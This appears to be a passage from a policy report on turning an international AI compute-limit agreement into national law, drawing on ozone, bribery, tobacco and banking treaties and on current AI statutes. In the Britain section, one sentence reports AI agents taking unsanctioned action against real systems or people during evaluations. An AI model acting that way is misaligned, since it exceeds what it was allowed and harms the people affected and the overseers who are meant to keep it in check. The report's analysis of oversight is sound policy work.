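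The Protocol allowed exemptions for uses that the parties agreed were critical. For 2005, the United States asked for about 10,000 metric tons. The parties approved 8,942, of which 7,659 could come from new production or imports and the rest from existing stocks. In their decisions, the parties also said that countries should take available stocks into account. The EPA allowed the full 7,659 tons, even though the national stockpile appeared to be at least as large as the whole year's allocation. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert estimated that the new production would lead to more than 10 deaths and 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

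In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the NRDC. It held that decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. If the decisions were law, the court reasoned, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body or let diplomats amend a treaty without the Senate. The court gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, after which diplomats agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and said nobody would think that American drivers had to obey it.

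The ruling may be narrower than it sounds. In his concurrence, Judge Harry Edwards stressed that the Protocol only promised a later agreement and did not suggest that such agreements would bind domestic courts. A case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), treats the constitutional passage as unnecessary to the decision. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) raises the question of whether decisions of this kind are only political.

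Even on the court's reading, the EPA could put the parties' figures into a regulation, and that regulation bound companies. Suppose the body running an AI agreement lowered the training limit from 10^24 FLOP to 5×10^23. If the American statute contained the old number, a developer could keep training up to that limit until Congress amended the statute. If the statute gave automatic effect to the international body's decisions, the new limit would apply immediately, but a developer could raise the constitutional objection from the methyl bromide case, which the Supreme Court has not settled.

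A safer design would require an American agency to adopt each new threshold by regulation before a fixed deadline. Supporters of the agreement could then sue if the agency missed the deadline, because the duty would come from Congress. The drawback is that rulemaking can be slow. The EPA issued its methyl bromide rule about nine months after the parties had agreed on the quantities, and some AI proposals would have the parties review thresholds every year. An emergency procedure would help, but the statute would have to include that too.

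Worldwide, the parties to the ozone treaty have ended about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it controls. American use of one of them, methyl bromide, had fallen to less than 39% of its 1991 level by 2006. National law was only part of the reason. Companies could usually find substitutes, and some expected to profit from selling them. According to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, some scholars call ozone a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning its members largely wanted the same thing.

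AI has some of the same advantages. Like CFCs in the 1980s, frontier models come from a small number of companies, and officials can regulate the chips required to develop them. But a refrigerator maker could change chemicals and still sell refrigerators, while a developer that obeyed the 10^24 limit would have to give up the larger model, which may be the product it most wants to sell.

### When companies break a law that already exists

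China had banned the production of CFC-11, a chemical used in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that worldwide emissions were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Some foam makers had apparently gone back to CFC-11 because it was cheap. Chinese officials then inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The ban had been in place throughout, so the drop probably came from detection and enforcement.

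Detection was easier because CFC-11 escapes into the air, where monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan could measure it. A secret training run emits nothing as distinctive. It uses a lot of electricity, but so do lawful data centres, so inspectors would need access to the chips or their records to tell the difference.

The Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has required governments since 1999 to make it a crime for their companies to bribe officials abroad. Its members review one another in stages. Early reviews mainly checked whether each country had passed a suitable law and could apply it. "Phase 3" reviews, which began in 2010, examined whether governments were punishing offenders.

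*Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) used this change to study foreign companies in Vietnam. The treaty's member countries had already passed their laws, so new statutes could not easily explain a fall in bribery after 2010. The study compared companies from member countries, mostly Japan and South Korea, with companies from places outside the treaty, mostly Taiwan and Singapore.

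Companies seldom admit to bribery, so the researchers used a method that didn't require any company to say whether it had paid a bribe. One group of companies received a list of harmless activities and said how many they had done, without saying which. Another group received the same list with a bribe added. If the first group averaged 1.50 activities and the second 1.75, for example, about a quarter of companies had paid the bribe. Using surveys from 2010 to 2016, the researchers estimated that around 25% of companies overall had paid "informal fees" when registering their business.

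Before Phase 3, companies from treaty countries were slightly more likely to bribe than companies from other countries. Afterwards, their rate of bribery at registration fell by nearly 20 percentage points, while the rate among companies from non-treaty countries rose. The fall came mainly from a small group of companies whose home governments actively prosecuted foreign bribery. Among companies from treaty countries with weak enforcement, the rate stayed roughly level. Results for bribes in government contracts were too unclear to support a conclusion.

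This is the best evidence here that enforcing a statute matters more than having one, though the study covers only one country and only a few companies drove the result. Jensen and Malesky also suggest that companies from countries with weak enforcement may have refrained from bribing more because they feared for their reputations. If so, public reviews can have some influence even without many prosecutions. An AI agreement could copy those reviews cheaply. In one, from Phase 3, reviewers criticised Australia because only one of 28 referrals to its federal police had led to prosecutions.

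Bribery rose among companies the treaty did not cover, an effect Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) call "regulatory leakage". The Duke Center for International Development reports that the increase was large enough to offset the fall among companies the treaty covered. The same could happen with AI if the United States and China enforced a limit and developers elsewhere took the customers that American and Chinese companies had given up. Control of advanced chips might prevent some of this, whereas no comparable control exists over cash for bribes.

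Enforcement can also weaken while the law stays in place. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in new investigations under the American foreign bribery statute. The Justice Department resumed them in June under narrower guidelines, although Congress had not changed the statute. A developer might respond to a similar pause in AI enforcement within weeks.

### What treaties achieve on average

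The World Health Organization's tobacco convention is meant to change the behavior of both an industry and its customers. Governments adopted it in 2003, and by 2019 it bound 181 countries. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) examined whether it had made cigarette consumption fall faster. The data ran from 1970 to 2015 and covered 71 countries that account for over 95% of the world's cigarettes.

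The study used two methods. The first tested whether the yearly change in consumption shifted after 2003. The second used each country's economy, politics and tobacco industry to predict how much people would have smoked without the treaty. Neither showed that the worldwide decline had sped up. The result was the same when the start date was 1999, when negotiations began, or the year the treaty became binding on each country.

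The worldwide average hid opposite results in richer and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the model predicted, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that stricter rules in rich countries may have pushed tobacco companies to concentrate on poorer ones. Rising incomes in poorer countries also made cigarettes more affordable, and the study could not separate these causes with any certainty.

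The study provides little evidence against national tobacco laws, because it did not compare countries that had passed strong laws with countries that had not. The researchers cite other work showing that taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free rules reduce smoking when governments fully apply them. The disappointing result concerns the treaty as a way of getting governments to fully apply these measures. The main test also included countries such as the United States and Indonesia, which never ratified the treaty.

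A treaty can also help a government defend a law it has already passed. When the tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's cigarette packaging rules before an international tribunal, Uruguay relied on the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) and won in 2016. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes the treaty's role in that defence as being of "paramount importance". A country that restricted a foreign AI developer might face a similar claim under an investment treaty, and an international AI agreement might help it defend the restriction.

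The tobacco treaty is a fairly poor model for frontier AI in one respect, because it has to influence more than a billion smokers as well as the companies, whereas a limit on AI training would need to influence far fewer people. The tobacco industry's shift to less regulated countries is more relevant, because an AI developer can rent computing power abroad.

The broadest evidence comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022). *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* reviews 224 studies and statistically combines the results of the 82 better ones. The team found the studies by searching 11 databases and going through 24,096 records, as its leader explains for Democracy Without Borders. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security had mostly disappointing results, while those on trade and finance were exceptions.

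Trade agreements may succeed partly because governments sign them when their exporters already want to sell more, and a government that breaks one risks losing access to a market. An AI agreement would probably resemble a security treaty more than a trade treaty, so these exceptions give its supporters little reassurance. But an average over such different agreements is a weak guide to any one of them. The ozone treaty, for example, did well although it belongs to the environmental group.

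The review's finding that enforcement mechanisms could help is more useful, and Poirier and Hoffman pass it on as advice to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. But the finding is about mechanisms in the treaties themselves. A treaty might allow sanctions against a country without giving anyone a way to punish a company, so the finding does not show that national criminal laws work.

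The same review gives some support to people who doubt that law is the main influence. Successful treaties seem to work largely through socialisation and shared norms rather than long-term legal mechanisms, according to a summary in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*. If that applies to AI, negotiations might change what governments and developers regard as acceptable before any legislature votes. Relying on this would be risky with only a handful of developers, because one that rejected the norm could defeat the agreement's purpose.

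*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) draws on lessons from past technologies to recommend narrow agreements on particular problems, such as autonomous weapons, over a general treaty on AI. A narrow agreement would also give legislatures less to put into national law.

### Banking standards that bind no state

The Basel banking standards are the main counterexample to the idea that a treaty has to come first. They come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors whose charter states that its decisions have no legal force. No country ratifies the standards, yet they have influenced how much capital banks hold in most of the world.

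Capital is roughly the money that a bank's owners stand to lose before its depositors do. The first Basel Accord, in 1988, called for international banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank needed $8 million in capital for $100 million in ordinary business loans, but $4 million for the same amount in home mortgages, which the Accord treated as half as risky.

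National authorities turned these figures into binding rules. In the United States, regulators could act without a new statute because Congress had told them in 1983 to set minimum capital levels for banks. The European Community put similar requirements into directives, which its member states wrote into national law. A Basel Committee study found that the average capital ratio of major banks in the leading industrial countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Banks had other reasons to raise capital during those years, including pressure from investors, so the standards cannot account for the whole increase.

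The Basel Accord also left gaps that banks exploited, for example by moving loans off their books. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee adopted much stricter standards and began publishing reviews of how faithfully its members applied them. In 2014 it judged the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant". The EU still kept several of its departures from the standards, and both it and the United States have postponed parts of the later ones. The flexibility of a non-binding standard lets governments adopt it quickly, but it also lets them weaken it.

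The Basel banking accords are good evidence that an informal international agreement can change how companies behave when national regulators already have strong powers. A bank needs a licence to operate lawfully, and its supervisor can examine its accounts, limit its dividends and, in the worst case, close it. Banks also have a commercial reason to comply, because investors and foreign regulators may distrust a bank that doesn't meet the standards.

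Frontier developers can generally train a model without a licence. CAISI, the American testing body, can evaluate models that companies agree to share, but it cannot order a developer to stop training one. If the example agreement were an informal standard like Basel's, Congress would have to give some agency powers closer to those of a bank supervisor before the United States could adopt the agreement's thresholds quickly.

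## Which AI laws could carry an agreement, and what they lack

The European Union, China and several American states already have binding AI laws that apply to frontier developers, and a country that joined the example agreement would probably want to build on them. These laws mostly require developers to document their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so a developer could meet those requirements while training a model at three times the agreement's limit.

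### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has the most extensive duties on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will.

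These duties began in August 2025, with two extra years for models already on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $47 billion a year, Anthropic's annualized rate in May, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. But these powers apply to models on the EU market. The Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and it gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run.

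The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new Act, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. If it lowered the figure to 10^24, more developers would have to test their models and report incidents, but their training would still be lawful.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic earned every 11 minutes at its May rate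 of revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators first passed would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that ban.

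Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Connecticut's narrower law covers whistleblowers and how companies report risks internally.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials halt a training run. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, groups both with SB 315 as laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

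### The gap between the thresholds

The example agreement's limit is 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American states'. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Most of them were well below 10^26, so a regulator relying on the state laws would have no reason to hear from many of the companies the agreement is meant to stop.

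The gap would be smaller under some other proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which set thresholds. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP and regulate it from 10^25, the threshold already in the AI Act. They would also start regulating chip clusters at the equivalent of roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s, compared with 16 in the example agreement. If negotiators chose numbers like these, existing laws would already cover most of the companies the agreement needs to bind, but legislatures would still have to add the prohibition.

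### Have these laws changed what developers do?

These laws have changed what developers publish. Anthropic released a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, but Meta refused. The leading developers had already promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so some of these documents would probably exist without the laws.

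There seems to be no public evidence that any of these laws has led a developer to cancel or shrink a training run. The pauses of 2026 followed security incidents at the companies concerned, so they are hard to attribute to a statute. It is also early to judge these laws, since the RAISE Act is not yet in force, the Illinois audits have not begun, and the Commission has had the power to fine for only a few months.

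Incident reports may also miss a good deal. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, who found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. A training run that broke a treaty limit without causing harm might never appear in these reports.

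### Congress after the November elections

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. Like the state laws, it uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Large developers would have to follow a published safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

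Unlike the state laws, the bill would let the Secretary suspend the development, including the training, of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison.

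This power can be used quickly enough to interrupt a training run, but it does not fit the example agreement well. The bill would not cover a run of 3×10^24 FLOP. Even above 10^26 FLOP, a ten-year ban would need about 40 renewals, each with new evidence of imminent danger. The agreement's limit does not depend on such evidence.

Two other provisions could make an agreement harder to implement. The Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but not lower it. The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Other statutes would not authorize such a restriction unless they expressly referred to the section on emergency orders. A president acting on such a risk could therefore no longer rely on export law for an order like the one Anthropic received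 in June. An act implementing an AI agreement should expressly refer to the section so that a developer could not use that section to challenge the training limit.

Other proposals go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public from AI risks. Of the current bills, this one is closest to the example agreement. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would bar models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems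 help build more capable ones, until federal safeguards are in place.

Any of these would be easier to pass in the House than to enact. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both houses, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Those 11 would also be enough to approve a treaty, but a president who opposed the treaty would not submit it.

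The FRONTIER Act will lapse with the present Congress in January and will have to be reintroduced. Trahan is rewriting it to require more incident reporting and to add audits of recursive self-improvement. As of 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If he withdrew his support, the bill would lose its leading Republican supporter just as it began to need Republican votes.

Chip controls may become law sooner. In November, leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill. One candidate, the Chip Security Act, would require ways to check where exported chips are. The Act could help with the agreement's third clause abroad, but it would not make an American company register the chips in its own building.

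### Whether federal rules would replace state ones

Congress can displace state law by statute, and the proposals differ in how much they would displace. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, released in June, would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. That ban would clearly have covered a state limit on training compute.

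The version introduced in July is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would also displace many state licensing schemes, because it covers rules requiring developers to get approval before training a model. It does not list flat limits on compute, so a state could argue that it was still free to adopt one.

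Trahan's November revision would instead let more protective state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, wants one standard across all 50 states because conflicting definitions and duties raise costs, particularly for small companies. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

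Butler's approach has an advantage for an international agreement because the other parties need to know that the training limit applies in every American state, and they aren't harmed if California also requires a safety plan. Schruers's concern is more serious for the approval system in the second clause, since a developer might face two regulators who disagree about the same training run. An implementing act could give the federal regulator sole authority over approvals and leave other state rules in place.

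Without an implementing act, the agreement would displace little state law. A self-executing treaty overrides conflicting state laws, but it would not conflict with SB 53, because a developer can publish the safety framework SB 53 requires and also stay below the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the treaty were not self-executing, a court would have even less reason to set a state law aside.

The administration has sometimes weakened state AI laws without a statute, using an executive order, lawsuits and direct pressure on legislators. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder one after xAI and the Justice Department sued, but before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A Utah bill on frontier developers died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". State laws may therefore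 be an unreliable way to carry an agreement.

### Britain, China and the middle powers

The British government said in 2024 that it would put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. The country's AI Security Institute tests models that companies agree to provide. In July 2026 it reported 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The institute can publish such findings but has no statutory power to order a developer to act on them.

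China has had binding AI rules since 2022, covering recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The measures mainly cover content, personal data and the quality of training data. They exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public and set no limit on computation.

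China could probably fill this gap faster than the United States. Its 2023 measures took effect about four months after the draft was published. But a new rule would reassure the other parties only if they could check that officials were applying it to Chinese developers.

A working draft by Schwab and colleagues, with data up to 30 July 2026, examines twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how companies use and sell AI. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the evaluation bodies could act on what they found.

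The prohibitions also have a different target from those in the example agreement. They concern what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They can be used to punish someone who uses a model for fraud, but they do not apply to the company that trained the model while the model is still in the laboratory.

The survey counts France and Canada as having no frontier developer because Mistral and Cohere fall below California's 10^26 threshold. Under a limit of 10^24, both countries could well have companies to regulate at home. They would then need a law on training, not just conditions on foreign products.

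### Reaching developers through the market

A state with no developers of its own can still attach conditions to the sale of foreign developers' products. It would ban anyone from offering a model in the country unless the developer had complied with the agreement's training limit. The developer would have to appoint a local representative, who would file evidence of how much computation the training used, preferably with an auditor's report. If the evidence was false or missing, the regulator could fine the company and order cloud providers and app stores to stop offering the model.

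The AI Act already works in much this way. It applies to developers anywhere that put general-purpose models on the EU market, and most of those based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Trade law gives some support for conditions on how foreign producers make their goods. In a dispute over shrimp fishing that killed sea turtles, the World Trade Organization's judges first faulted the United States for applying its import ban unfairly, then accepted a revised version in 2001.

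Researchers disagree about how much such rules can change what companies do elsewhere. Christoph, cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that developers can easily comply with AI rules market by market, selling the same model everywhere but preparing the required paperwork only for Europe. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much.

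A training limit would strengthen Iradukunda's side of the argument, because a developer cannot use paperwork to bring a model trained with 3×10^24 FLOP under a limit of 10^24. The developer would have to train a smaller model for that market, follow the limit everywhere, or leave. Many companies would leave a small country, but they would find it much harder to leave the EU or a group of middle powers with the same condition.

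This kind of pressure worked in Italy in 2023, when the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. It made these changes to keep a market of about 59 million people, but giving up a larger model would be a much bigger sacrifice.

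Market conditions also do not cover a developer that keeps its best model for internal use, and they are hard to apply to models that anyone can download. Anton Leicht, also discussed in the survey, argues that middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI, because the United States would resist foreign attempts to constrain its developers. This objection has some force, and Washington could retaliate against a country that kept American models out. The objection would be weaker if the United States had joined the agreement and the condition only repeated a limit it had accepted.

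### What an implementing act would contain

A country with frontier developers would have to turn the agreement's promises into duties on particular people. The table gives an outline.

| Clause | Duty in national law | What existing laws supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training above 10^24 FLOP | No person may start or continue a training run above the limit | Definitions of training compute, and thresholds of 10^25 (EU) and 10^26 (California, New York) | The prohibition, a power to stop a run, and penalties for completing one |
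| Approval between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | A developer must apply before training, wait for a decision and admit monitors | Notice to the Commission above 10^25; incident reports in the EU and California, and in New York from 2027; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Approval before training, and monitoring while it happens |
| No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility | The owner must register the chips, keep them at an approved site and admit inspectors | American export controls on sales of chips abroad | A domestic register, a duty to move chips, rights of entry and any compensation |

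**Coverage.** The prohibition should bind whoever controls the training run, and cloud providers should have to refuse customers who lack approval. The agreement also sets a stricter limit, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of models that existed when it took effect. To stop a developer from dividing one large run into several small ones, the act could follow the FRONTIER Act and add later fine-tuning to the original total. It would also need a way to grant exemptions, because the agreement lets its technical body permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

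**Changing the thresholds.** After *NRDC v. EPA*, the safest course is for a domestic regulator to adopt each change itself, which would require the power to lower the limit as well as raise it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold could not apply until 180 days after publication, which is far too long. The agreement's emergency reductions normally expire after 30 days, five months before a domestic rule on that timetable would start.

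**Reporting and approval.** The act would have to make developers submit the report the agreement requires on a planned run, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes introducing approval in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large runs, then submit a "safety case" like those for nuclear power plants, and eventually wait for permission, as companies do before launching a rocket.

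**Inspection.** Inspectors would need a right to enter data centres and, in the United States, a procedure for getting warrants. Belfield describes a less intrusive check in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. This could reduce the number of visits, but it works only for chips the regulator already knows about.

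**Penalties.** A daily fine suits a violation that lasts for months, but a large developer could pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, so even the FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day might come to only $20 million. A fine set as a share of worldwide turnover, as in the AI Act, would be a better deterrent. The act should also let a court order the developer to delete the model. One precedent is a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, in which the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures.

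**Training abroad.** The act could cover the country's own companies and their subsidiaries wherever they train. Foreign developers are harder to reach, but many depend on American chips. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that had been renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries. Belfield would go further and refuse advanced chips to any country whose regulation of frontier AI had not passed an international review. The main remaining tool for developers that already had enough chips would be a condition on market access.

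**Trade secrets.** Developers will object most to showing their code and data to foreign inspectors. The agreement provides for on-site review and a log of who views the data, and it forbids inspectors to remove storage devices. An implementing act would have to back these rules with penalties for officials who leak. The FRONTIER Act offers a partial model, because it would exempt verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests and let companies remove trade secrets from the versions they publish. However, it assumes that readers of the full reports answer to the American government, and no existing AI law has had to protect a company's secrets from a rival state's inspectors.
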